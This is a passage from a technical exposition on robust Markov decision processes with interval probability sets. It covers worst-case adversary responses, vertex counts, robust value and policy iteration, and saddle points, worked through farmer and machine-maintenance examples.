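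For interval sets, an assignment is a vertex exactly when at most one outcome's probability lies strictly inside its interval. If two do, the adversary can shift a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to the other, or the same amount in the opposite direction. The original assignment is halfway between the two results, so it is not a vertex. Conversely, suppose at most one probability is strictly inside its interval and the assignment lies between two others in the set. A number at the end of an interval cannot lie strictly between two different numbers in that interval, so all three assignments agree on every outcome whose probability is at an end. They also agree on any remaining outcome, because each assignment sums to one.

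With three outcomes, the uncertainty set can be drawn inside a triangle. Each point of the triangle represents one way of dividing the probability among the outcomes, and each corner gives one outcome probability 1. Each interval restricts the probabilities to a strip parallel to one side, and the uncertainty set is the region where the three strips overlap. The farmer's set is a hexagon.

The number of vertices grows quickly. Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, gives the maximum for $n$ outcomes as

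$$\frac{n!}{\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor! \; \left\lceil \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rceil!},$$

where the brackets round $(n-1)/2$ down and up. This counts the $n$ ways to choose the exception and, for each, the ways to put about half of the other outcomes at their upper bounds. It gives 6 for three outcomes and 1,260 for ten.

Ten outcomes reach the maximum number of vertices if each has the interval [1/11, 1/9]. At every vertex, four of them are at 1/9, five are at 1/11 and one is at 10/99. If the interval is [1/20, 1/9] instead, eight outcomes are at the upper bound at every vertex, and there are only 90 vertices. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example with 20 outcomes, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1. It has 184,756 vertices, one for each way of choosing the ten outcomes that get 0.1. Škulj's maximum for 20 outcomes is ten times that number.

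Bounds on combinations of outcomes, such as a forecast that the chance of either frost or hail is between 0.2 and 0.3, allow even more vertices. Wallner (2005), in *Maximal Number of Vertices of Polytopes Defined by F-Probabilities*, proved that the maximum for $n$ outcomes is $n!$ when the bounds cover every combination and each bound is attainable. This settled a conjecture that the statistician Kurt Weichselberger made in the early 1990s. For ten outcomes, the maximum is 3,628,800.

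Checking every vertex soon becomes impractical, but the adversary can avoid it by sorting the outcomes by value, because their order determines which probabilities belong at which end of their intervals. Sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, and the single pass through the list afterwards takes about $n$ more. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, contrast this with $n^{3.5}L$ for a general linear program, where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the problem. With 1,000 outcomes, $n \log n$ is about 10,000, while $n^{3.5}$ is about 30 billion. These figures describe worst-case growth, not running times, and good linear-programming software is usually much faster than its worst case.

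The number of vertices has also caused problems in theoretical work. Researchers can convert a decision problem with interval probabilities into an ordinary game in which each vertex is a separate move for the adversary. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues found that an earlier claim of a fast exact method had relied on known results for such games. The conversion doesn't support the claim, because the game can be exponentially larger than the original problem.

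### Each policy has its own worst case

The farmer could instead plant a drought-resistant crop that earns 90 in a dry season, 40 in a normal one and 10 in a wet one. The intervals are the same, but now the wet season is the worst outcome. The adversary raises its probability to 0.6, gives the remaining 0.1 to the normal season and leaves the dry season at 0.1. The worst case is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with expected earnings of $9 + 12 + 6 = 27$. Each crop's worst case is the other's best case.

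The farmer could also plant half the land with each crop, which would earn 45, 40 or 55. The next table gives the expected value of all three plans at each of the six vertices, with each plan's lowest value in bold.

| Dry, normal, wet | First crop | Drought-resistant crop | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | **42** | 51 | 46.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 50 | 41 | **45.5** |
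| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 60 | 33 | 46.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 68 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 72 | **27** | 49.5 |

Each plan has a different worst case, so no single row is the worst for every plan. An analyst who used the first crop's worst case to judge both crops would value them at 42 and 51, and so would favour the drought-resistant crop, whose true worst-case value is 27. Letting the adversary respond to each plan separately gives the correct comparison, which favours the first crop, 42 to 27.

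Planting half the land with each crop has a higher worst-case value than planting either crop alone. Both halves face the same season, so the adversary must choose one set of probabilities for both, and what hurts one crop helps the other. If each half could face its own worst case, the plan would be worth only 34.5, the average of 42 and 27.

A single pessimistic assignment suffices when all the plans rank the outcomes in the same order. If every crop did worse the drier the season, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would be the worst case for all of them, however much their earnings differed. The plans don't have to agree on the full order. Škulj shows that two lists of values have the same worst case if the same outcome is the exception in both and the same outcomes lie below and above it. In Škulj's example, four outcomes each have the interval [1/5, 1/3]. The values 4, 1, 3, 2 and the values 1, −1, 2,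 0 rank the two best outcomes differently, but the worst case for both is (1/5, 1/3, 1/5, 4/15).

In a sequence of decisions, the value of an outcome includes everything that may happen afterwards, so it depends on what the decision maker plans to do later. *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Wu and Koutsoukos, 2008) therefore defines the minimising model separately for each policy. Planning algorithms re-sort the outcomes whenever their estimates of these values change. The algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper estimate for every state and finds the adversary's response to each separately, since the two estimates can rank the outcomes differently.

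## The adversary's best response to a policy over many steps

The farmer's outcomes had fixed values, so the adversary only had to sort them. Over many steps, the value of an outcome depends on the probabilities the adversary picks for later states, so it has to choose all its probabilities together.

### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine earns 10 in every period in which it works and nothing while it is broken. A working machine fails before the next period with probability $f$, which lies in [0.1, 0.3]. A repair crew fixes a broken machine by the next period with probability $r$, which lies in [0.4, 0.8]. The owner's policy is to run the machine when it works and send the crew when it doesn't. The discount factor is 0.9.

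Let $v_W$ be the expected discounted earnings starting with a working machine, and $v_B$ the same starting with a broken one. Each equals the current earnings plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state:

$$v_W = 10 + 0.9\,[(1-f)\,v_W + f\,v_B], \qquad v_B = 0.9\,[r\,v_W + (1-r)\,v_B].$$

The solution of these two equations is

$$v_W = \frac{100(1+9r)}{1+9f+9r}, \qquad v_B = \frac{900r}{1+9f+9r}.$$

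The intervals have two ends each, which gives four combinations.

| Failure $f$ | Repair $r$ | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 65.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 75.2 | 66.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 63.0 | 49.3 |

The difference $v_W - v_B$ is $100/(1+9f+9r)$, which is always positive. A working machine is therefore worth more than a broken one whatever the probabilities are, so the adversary makes failure as likely and repair as unlikely as the intervals allow. In the long run, the machine works four sevenths of the time in this worst case and eight ninths of the time in the best case.

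### The adversary's own MDP

The adversary's task has the same form as the decision maker's. Once the owner has committed to a stationary policy, the adversary faces a sequence of states, makes a choice in each, and wants the total discounted reward to come out as low as possible. Grand-Clément calls this problem the *adversarial MDP*. Its parts are as follows:

- The states are those of the original problem.
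- An action in state $s$ is a choice of admissible probabilities for that state, with one probability vector for each action the policy might take there.
- The adversary's reward is minus the decision maker's expected reward for the period.
- The chance of moving to a next state is the average of the chosen vectors, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

In the machine example, the adversary's actions in the working state are the vectors $(1-f, f)$ with $f$ between 0.1 and 0.3. There are infinitely many, but the usual theory of MDPs still applies because the intervals include their endpoints and the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the adversary's choice.

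A stationary deterministic policy for the adversary chooses probabilities in each state, so it is exactly one member of the uncertainty set. This match depends on rectangularity, because a player in an MDP can choose its action in each state independently of its actions in other states, and the adversary could not do that if several states shared a probability. The match also requires the decision maker's policy to be stationary. If the policy depended on the past, the current state would not be enough to predict the decision maker's next action.

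The adversary gains nothing by randomizing, because tossing a coin between two admissible probability vectors has the same effect as choosing their average, which the intervals also allow.

Since the adversary's problem is an MDP, it has a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that may follow. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{U}_s$ the set of admissible probabilities out of $s$. The worst-case value function solves

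$$v(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Interval MDPs are (s,a)-rectangular, so the adversary can minimise the inner sum separately for each action. Each minimisation is the problem the adversary faced in the farmer example, with $r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')$ as the value of outcome $s'$, so the sorting procedure solves it.

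If rewards do not depend on the next state, the outcomes have the same order for every state and action, so one sort of the states by value is enough for all of them.

This equation has a unique solution $v$, and $v(s)$ is the lowest value that any admissible assignment can give the policy from $s$. A single assignment achieves the lowest value from every starting state, so the adversary does not need to know where the decision maker will begin. For the machine's owner, for example, (0.3, 0.4) is worst whether the machine is working or broken on the first day.

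### Solving the adversary's problem

The unknown $v$ appears on both sides of the equation. *Value iteration* deals with this by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any guess, such as 0 for every state.
2. In each state, find the admissible probabilities that make the right-hand side smallest under the current guess.
3. Take the resulting numbers as the new guess, and go back to step 2.

For the machine this gives the following values.

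| Round | Working | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 62.7 | 49.0 |

With a starting guess of 0, the values after $t$ rounds are the worst-case values of a problem that stops after $t$ periods, so the adversary's choice may change from one round to the next. Suppose a fork leads to one of two states, with wide intervals for both, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first state gives a reward of 5 once and nothing afterwards, while the second gives nothing in its first period and 10 in every later one. After one round the states have values of 5 and 0, so the adversary steers the decision maker towards the second. After two rounds the values are 5 and 9, and from then on the adversary prefers the first.

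The rounds converge because the adversary's minimisation cannot magnify an error. Take two guesses that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Under any fixed probabilities, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, since the guesses enter only as a discounted average. The two minima over the same set of probabilities can then differ by no more than $\gamma d$ either. If one of the guesses is the true $v$, which the update leaves unchanged, then each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$:

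$$\max_s |v_t(s) - v(s)| \le \gamma^t \max_s |v_0(s) - v(s)|.$$

The machine's largest error starts at 63.0, so after 50 rounds it is at most $0.9^{50} \times 63.0 \approx 0.32$. The actual error is 0.29, close to the bound. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error by the same factor would take about ten times as many rounds.

The program can bound its error without knowing the true $v$. If a round changes no value by more than $\delta$, the guess before that round was within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true $v$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a largest change of 0.005 guarantees an error of at most 0.05.

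An analyst often wants the worst probabilities as well as the worst value. Suppose a guess is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ everywhere, and let $P$ be the probabilities that are worst under that guess. Grand-Clément's bound is that the policy's value under $P$ exceeds the worst-case value by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

To see why, let $e$ be the largest gap between $v$ and the policy's value under $P$. Updating the guess once gives the same numbers whether the adversary uses $P$ or minimises afresh. These numbers are within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of $v$ and within $\gamma(e + \varepsilon)$ of the policy's value under $P$. So $e \le \gamma(e+\varepsilon) + \gamma\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the bound.

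At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 18, so an error of 0.05 in the guess could leave the adversary's choice up to 0.9 short of its best. This loss can occur when two outcomes have nearly equal values and the guess ranks them wrongly. The values of the machine's states are far apart, so the program has the exact worst probabilities from the second round on, long before it has the exact values.

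*Policy iteration* instead starts from some admissible probabilities and computes the policy's exact value under them by solving one linear equation per state. It then finds the worst probabilities for those values in each state, recomputes the exact values, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. For example, starting from the machine's best case, (0.1, 0.8), gives values of 90.1 and 79.1. Working is worth more than being broken, so the adversary switches to (0.3, 0.4), and the values drop to 63.0 and 49.3. Working is still worth more, so the worst probabilities stay the same and the procedure ends.

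The error of policy iteration also shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per round. In practice, policy iteration often needs far fewer rounds than value iteration, though each round takes more computation. With interval sets, it stops at an exact answer after finitely many rounds, because the sorting procedure always returns one of finitely many vertices, and every round before the last lowers at least one state's value while raising none.

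The worst-case value function is the largest $v$ for which each $v(s)$ is at most the right-hand side of the Bellman equation under every admissible choice of probabilities, so it can be found by solving an optimisation problem that contains no minimum. For the machine, this means maximising $v_W + v_B$ subject to four inequalities, one for each end of each interval. Listing every vertex would take too long in a large model. Instead, we can replace the minimum with the largest lower bound obtained by varying a number $t$, as in the one-step problem. This gives an equivalent linear program with one extra variable for each possible transition and one for each state-action pair.

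### The range of values a policy can have

Reversing the sort gives the best case, and the two calculations together give a range of values for each state. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean call this *interval policy evaluation*. For the machine, the range is [63.0, 90.1] in the working state and [49.3, 79.1] in the broken state. These are the narrowest intervals that contain the policy's value under every admissible assignment of probabilities.

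Their method relies on the fact that one MDP in the set minimises the policy's value in all states at once, and another maximises it. Wu and Koutsoukos, who restate the theorem, call these the policy-minimising and policy-maximising MDPs. The lower ends of the machine's two ranges both come from the same assignment, (0.3, 0.4). So if the machine is equally likely to start out working or broken, the worst-case return is the average of the two lower ends, 56.2.

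Other combinations of values from the two ranges may be impossible. For example, no admissible machine is worth 90.1 when working and 49.3 when broken, because the broken state is always worth 78% to 88% as much as the working state.

The bounded-parameter model also allows intervals on rewards. When these are separate from the transitions, they add no difficulty. The adversary can choose the lowest reward, since a lower reward never raises the total. If the working machine earned between 8 and 10, the adversary would choose 8, and both worst-case values would fall by a fifth, to 50.4 and 39.5.

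These results depend on discounting. When the discount factor is 1, the machine's total earnings are infinite under every assignment, and the argument for convergence fails because a round no longer has to shrink the error. A common undiscounted goal is the probability of ever reaching a target. The equation for it can have many solutions, because a state that leads only to itself has the equation $v = v$, which any number satisfies.

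Wu and Koutsoukos study how to maximise that probability. They prove that interval value iteration still converges to the correct answer, which is the smallest solution, if it starts from 0, and that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For this, they first merge groups of states in which a policy could circulate forever. The policy-minimising MDP exists in the undiscounted case too.

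### Why the interval ends are enough

The sorting procedure implies that some worst case is at a vertex in every state. A direct proof also shows how the return depends on the probabilities, and why changing them in several states at once can affect it differently from changing them in one.

Fix the policy and all transition probabilities except those out of one state $s$. To keep the notation short, suppose the policy takes a single action there, with probability $p(s')$ of moving to $s'$. For any starting state $z$, let $G(z)$ be the expected discounted reward before the process first arrives in $s$. Let $H(z)$ be the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of periods until that arrival, and $\gamma^\tau$ counts as 0 if the process never arrives. Then

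$$v(z) = G(z) + H(z)\,v(s).$$

Neither $G$ nor $H$ depends on the probabilities out of $s$, since both cover only what happens before the process leaves $s$. For $s$ itself, $G(s) = 0$ and $H(s) = 1$.

Each period spent in $s$ earns a reward and leads to some next state, so

$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,s') + \gamma G(s') + \gamma H(s')\,v(s)\big].$$

Collecting the terms with $v(s)$ gives

$$v(s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,[r(s,s') + \gamma G(s')]}{1 - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,H(s')}.$$

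The numerator and the denominator are both *affine* functions of the probabilities, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum. The denominator is at least $1-\gamma$ because $H$ never exceeds 1. If the policy randomises in $s$, its action probabilities enter both sums as extra weights, and both functions remain affine.

For the machine with $r$ fixed at 0.4, $H$ is about 0.783 for the broken state, so $v_W$ is approximately $10/(0.1 + 0.196f)$. As $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, $v_W$ falls steadily from 83.6 to 63.0.

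A ratio of affine functions cannot turn around along a straight line. If $x$ measures the position on the line, the ratio has the form $(a + bx)/(c + dx)$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{bc - ad}{(c+dx)^2}.$$

The sign of the derivative does not depend on $x$, so $v(s)$ rises along the whole line, falls along the whole line, or stays constant. The values of the other starting states move in the same direction as $v(s)$ or do not change, because $H(z)$ is never negative.

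If an admissible assignment has two probabilities for the same action strictly inside their intervals, the adversary can shift probability from one to the other. One of the two directions does not raise the value, and the adversary shifts in that direction until one of the two probabilities reaches an endpoint of its interval. The other probabilities don't change, so each shift puts at least one more probability at an endpoint. When at most one probability is left strictly inside its interval, the assignment for that action is a vertex.

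The adversary then does the same for the next action and the next state. Changing the probabilities out of one state does not affect those out of the others, so the probabilities already moved to vertices stay there. After finitely many shifts, every state is at a vertex, and the policy's value has not increased from any starting state. Since there are finitely many vertex assignments, one of them must be a worst case.

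Suppose the adversary starts at the midpoints of the machine's intervals, $f = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$, where the values are 78.0 and 65.9. Raising $f$ to 0.3 lowers them to 70.3 and 59.3, and then lowering $r$ to 0.4 lowers them to 63.0 and 49.3. The adversary would have reached the same point if it had changed $r$ first.

The proof has to go one state at a time, because changing the probabilities in several states together can put the minimum between the endpoints. Suppose a traveller goes left at a junction with probability $x$ and right otherwise, the left road is open with probability $x$, and the right road is open with probability $1-x$. The traveller gets through with probability $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, which is 1 at both ends and only 1/2 in the middle. Grand-Clément builds a five-state example with the same structure, in which a player's return behaves this way when a policy changes in several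 states at once. If the adversary can set the three probabilities separately, it does better at a vertex, by sending the traveller left and closing the left road.

Searching for the worst vertex by changing one state at a time can also fail. Grand-Clément points out that improving the return from a particular starting state may require changing two states together.

Suppose there is no discounting and the adversary currently sends a driver from a depot to the main road, which is worth 10. It could instead send the driver to a bridge, which is open and worth 20. Closing the bridge alone leaves the depot's value at 10, and diverting the driver alone raises it to 20, but doing both lowers it to 0. An adversary that considered one change at a time and tracked only the depot's value would therefore stop too early. One that tracked the value of every state would see that closing the bridge lowers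 the bridge's value from 20 to 0, and would divert the driver there in the next round. Value iteration and policy iteration avoid stopping too early because they update every state.

Checking every vertex is even less practical here than for a single choice, because the number of vertices multiplies from state to state. If a policy visits 20 states with two outcomes each, the adversary has $2^{20}$ vertices to choose from, a little over a million. Value iteration needs only 20 comparisons per round, one per state.

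### An adversary that can change its mind

The analyst also had to say whether the adversary must make the same choice each time a state recurs. For a stationary policy in an interval MDP with discounted rewards, Iyengar proved that the worst-case value is the same either way. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that Nilim and El Ghaoui independently introduced the same distinction, calling the two cases *time-stationary* and *time-varying*.

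An adversary that varies its probabilities with the date or with past events is using a history-dependent policy in the adversarial MDP. In a discounted MDP, some stationary policy is always at least as good as any history-dependent one, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its probabilities this way.

The claim also follows directly from the Bellman equation. Let $v$ be the worst-case value function. Whatever admissible probabilities the adversary picks in a period, and whatever it bases them on, the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ of the next state is at least $v$ of the current state, because $v$ is the minimum over all such picks. Chaining $T$ periods together gives

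$$v(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\big] + \gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_T)].$$

As $T$ grows, the last term vanishes and the first approaches the discounted return. So no schedule of failure and repair probabilities can push the working machine's value below 63.0, and the fixed choice (0.3, 0.4) attains this minimum.

Nor does it help a time-varying adversary to see the current state and action before it picks, as Grand-Clément shows for every (s,a)-rectangular set.

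An analyst can use the same worst-case value whether the failure rate is constant or drifts from month to month, as long as the rate stays inside its interval in every period.

The result depends on an infinite horizon and a stationary policy. If the process ended on a known date, the worst-case probabilities at the fork described earlier would be different for a traveller who arrived just before the end than for one who arrived long before, so an adversary free to vary its choice could do more harm. The same can happen if the policy depends on the past, because when the decision maker acts differently on a second visit to a state, different probabilities may be worst for that visit.

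Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, determined how far these results extend beyond intervals. They showed that the worst-case Bellman equation gives the true worst-case value of every stationary policy, for all rewards, discount factors and starting states, exactly when one member of the uncertainty set can minimise in all states at once, whatever numbers the adversary is minimising in each. Among closed convex sets, which contain every average of their members, only rectangular sets meet this condition.

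Sets that are not rectangular can also happen to pass the test. In one example, there are two states with one unknown probability each, and the set consists of the four corners of a square and its centre. This set is not rectangular, since it contains the centre but not the midpoints of the sides. It still passes because the centre is never the only worst case, so the adversary can ignore it.

If rewards do not depend on the next state, the test is easier to pass, and some convex sets that are not rectangular also pass it. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every convex set that passes this easier test, a fixed adversary and a time-varying one give a stationary policy the same worst-case value. But such a set also gives each stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set containing it, so using it instead of the rectangular set does not make the analysis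 any less cautious.

### When several assignments are equally bad

The worst-case return is unique, but more than one assignment of probabilities may produce it. One reason is that outcomes can have equal value, as in the one-step problem. For example, if insurance paid the owner 10 a period while the machine was broken, both states would be worth 100 and every admissible assignment would be a worst case.

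A second reason, which arises only over many steps, is that the adversary's choices in states the policy never reaches do not affect the return. Suppose the machine starts out working and cannot fail, so $f$ is 0. Its discounted return is 100 whatever the repair probability $r$ is, so every $r$ from 0.4 to 0.8 is a worst case. The value of the broken state still depends on $r$, and ranges from 78.3 to 87.8.

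Two programs can therefore compute the same return but different value functions. The solution of the Bellman equation is the lowest of these functions in every state, here 100 and 78.3. It is usually the safest one to report, because it remains a valid lower bound even if the machine is broken on the first day.

Ties can also keep policy iteration from stopping. A program that stops only when the probabilities no longer change could swap forever between two equally bad assignments. The usual remedy is to keep a state's old probabilities unless new ones give a strictly lower value.

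## Choosing the policy with the best worst case

So far, the owner's policy has been fixed and only the adversary has had a choice. To solve the max-min problem, the decision maker has to find the policy with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose the machine's owner can also maintain it while it works. Maintenance cuts earnings from 10 to 8 per period but lowers the interval for the failure probability from [0.1, 0.3] to [0.02, 0.08]. The repair interval is still [0.4, 0.8], and the discount factor is still 0.9. The formula for the value of a working machine stays the same, except that 80 replaces 100.

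| Policy while the machine works | Worst case | Interval midpoints | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without maintenance | 63.0 | 78.0 | 90.1 |
| Maintain | 69.2 | 74.7 | 78.3 |

An owner who plans with the midpoints of the probability intervals skips maintenance, while a max-min owner pays for maintenance. The max-min owner would also skip it if the upper end of the interval for the failure probability without maintenance were no higher than about 0.228.

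The owner can compare two policies directly. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million deterministic policies, so planners use methods that improve the choice in every state at once.

### Robust value iteration

The highest worst-case values solve an equation that contains both players' choices. For an interval MDP it is

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{(s,a)}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

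Robust value iteration solves it by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any guess for the value of each state.
2. For every state and action, use the sorting procedure to find the admissible probabilities that are worst under the current guess, and compute the resulting expected value.
3. In each state, take the highest of these numbers as the new guess.
4. Repeat until the guess hardly changes. Then choose, in each state, the action with the highest number.

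Here are the numbers for the owner, starting from 0.

| Round | Working: run | Working: maintain | New guess, working | New guess, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 16.28 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 31.5 |
| 50 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 53.8 |

Maintenance costs 2 now and lowers the worst-case failure probability by 0.22. Each avoided failure saves 0.9 times the difference between the values of a working and a broken machine, so maintenance is worthwhile when that difference exceeds $2/(0.9 \times 0.22) \approx 10.1$. In the second round the difference was exactly 10, so running the machine was slightly better. The owner should therefore skip maintenance when two periods remain and choose it when three or more remain.

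The rounds still converge when the decision maker chooses as well as the adversary, because taking the largest of several numbers cannot magnify an error, just as the adversary's choice cannot. Grand-Clément's bound of $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss from stopping early also applies to the policy that looks best under the guess. In the machine example, the policy is already right after three rounds, although the values are still far too low.

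### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration works with complete policies instead:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Compute its worst-case value function by solving the adversary's MDP.
3. In each state, compute the worst-case number for every action under these values, and switch to the best action. Keep the current action if it ties for best.
4. Stop if nothing changed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

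Suppose the owner starts by running the machine without maintenance. The worst-case values are 63.0 when it works and 49.3 when it is broken. Under these values, maintenance scores 63.7 in the working state, so the owner switches to it. The new policy's worst-case values are 69.2 and 54.1. Skipping maintenance now scores only 68.2, so the procedure stops after two evaluations.

A switch never lowers the worst-case value of any state. If the owner follows the new policy for one period and then returns to the old one, step 3 ensures that the worst case is at least as good as under the old policy, whatever the starting state. The same reasoning applies each time the return is postponed by another period, and so to following the new policy forever. An interval MDP has finitely many deterministic policies and every switch raises the value of at least one state, so the procedure ends, and its last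 policy solves the equation exactly.

Grand-Clément points out that each round of policy iteration takes much more computation than a round of value iteration, because step 2 requires solving a whole MDP. A planner who needs only an approximate answer may do better with value iteration.

### A saddle point for the machine

The solution of the equation is the best that any policy can guarantee, including policies that remember the past. Suppose the adversary lists, for every state and action, the probabilities that are worst under the final values, and the owner sees this list before choosing a policy. For the machine, the list is a failure probability of 0.3 without maintenance and 0.08 with it, and a repair probability of 0.4. The owner now faces an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, and the final values solve its Bellman equation. So even knowing the list, the owner can't earn more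 than 69.2 on average from a working machine. An owner who maintains the machine earns at least that much on average against any other list.

Maintenance and this list form a saddle point, because each is a best response to the other. Finding the list is the adversary's version of the problem, in which the adversary commits first and wants to leave the decision maker as little as possible. Committing first can never help the adversary, so

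$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \max_\pi R(\pi,P).$$

The two sides are equal exactly when a saddle point exists. Optimisers call this equality *strong duality*. When it holds, any policy that solves the left-hand problem forms a saddle point with any probabilities that solve the right-hand one.

However, not every best response of the adversary belongs to a saddle point. If the adversary lowered the failure probability without maintenance to 0.1, the return from maintaining the machine would still be 69.2, but an owner who knew about the change would skip maintenance and earn 83.6. An analyst who reports the worst-case probabilities should therefore include those for actions the policy never takes, because they are part of the reason the policy is best.

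Randomising between the two actions does not help the owner. The adversary sets the failure probability for each action separately, so in the worst case an even mix earns 9 per period with an average failure probability of 0.19. This is worth 65.6, less than the 69.2 from always maintaining. In every interval MDP, some deterministic stationary policy has the best worst case from every starting state.

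### When one unknown links two actions

Now suppose that both actions depend on a single unknown probability $p$ in [0.2, 0.9]. The first action wins a prize of 1 with probability $p$, and the second wins it with probability $1-p$. The uncertainty set links the two actions, so it is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular.

| Policy | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
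| Second action | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fixed action guarantees at most 0.2, while tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5. If the decision maker takes the first action with probability $x$, the chance of winning is

$$V(x,p) = xp + (1-x)(1-p) = 1 - x + p(2x-1).$$

For $x$ below one half, the adversary picks 0.9 and the worst case is $0.1 + 0.8x$. For $x$ above one half, it picks 0.2 and the worst case is $0.8 - 0.6x$. The two lines meet at $x = 1/2$, where the worst case is highest.

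For every policy, one end of the interval is a best response for the adversary, because $V$ is a straight line in $p$. But neither end belongs to a saddle point. If the adversary had to commit to $p = 0.2$, the decision maker would take the second action and win with probability 0.8. Only $p = 0.5$ limits the decision maker's probability of winning to 0.5. Checking only the ends therefore finds the worst case of a given policy but not the whole saddle point. This problem does not arise in an interval MDP, because the adversary can respond to each action separately and the sorting procedure puts each response at a vertex.

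The farmer's problem behaves like the coin toss. Planting half the land with each crop had a worst-case value of 45.5, against 42 for the first crop alone. The best split is 5/9 for the first crop and 4/9 for the drought-resistant one, which raises the worst-case value to 46. The saddle-point probabilities are 0.3 for a dry season, 0.4 for a normal one and 0.3 for a wet one. With these probabilities, both crops have an expected value of 46, so the farmer has no reason to change the split. The probabilities of the dry and normal seasons lie strictly inside their intervals.

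Farmers and gamblers with many options don't need to mix all of them. Grand-Clément proves that the mix never needs more actions than the number of unknowns that can vary independently in that state, plus one. With one unknown $p$, two actions are enough. With three seasons, the probabilities sum to one, so only two can vary independently and a farmer never needs more than three crops.

Mixing can also help when each action has its own unknown probability but the adversary has a limited budget for the state as a whole. Suppose two actions each win with an estimated probability of 0.6, and the adversary can lower the two chances by at most 0.2 in total. If the decision maker always picks the same action, the adversary can cut its chance of winning to 0.4. An even mix wins with the average of the two chances, which the adversary can lower only to 0.5. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient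 Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets with this kind of shared budget. They argue that such sets are less cautious than (s,a)-rectangular ones and typically lead to policies that perform better when the sets come from data.

### If the adversary sees the action

As with Ellsberg's urn, the coin helps only if the adversary has to choose before the toss. If the adversary sees the action first, it chooses 0.2 after the first action and 0.9 after the second. A decision maker who takes the first action with probability $x$ then wins with probability $0.2x + 0.1(1-x)$. The best policy is to take the first action every time, which guarantees a 0.2 chance of winning. Ignoring the link and giving each action its own interval would lead to the same result.

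In an example from Suilen, Badings and colleagues, one action has an expected reward of $100 - 50x$ and another has $50 + 50x$, where $x$ is an unknown between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing $x$, it picks 0.9 against the first and 0.1 against the second, and the decision maker gets 55 either way. If nature has to choose without seeing the action, its best choice is 0.5, and the decision maker gets 75.

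The decision maker has to randomise to secure the 75. Always taking the first action guarantees only 55, even if nature never observes an action, because nature knows the policy.

### Applying the minimax theorem one step at a time

The table for $p$ describes an ordinary zero-sum game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why the order of moves makes no difference once the decision maker can choose at random. It is harder to see why the order should not matter over many steps, because the usual minimax theorems require two conditions that the discounted return can violate. Along a straight line between two policies, the return must never dip below both of its end values, and along a straight line between two of the adversary's choices, it must never rise above both. The first condition failed for a traveller who changed direction in two states at once, whose chance was 1 at either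 extreme and only 1/2 in between.

Grand-Clément gets around this by applying a minimax theorem to a single step. Fix any numbers $v$ for the values of the next states. The expected value of one step from state $s$ is

$$L_s(\pi,P) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

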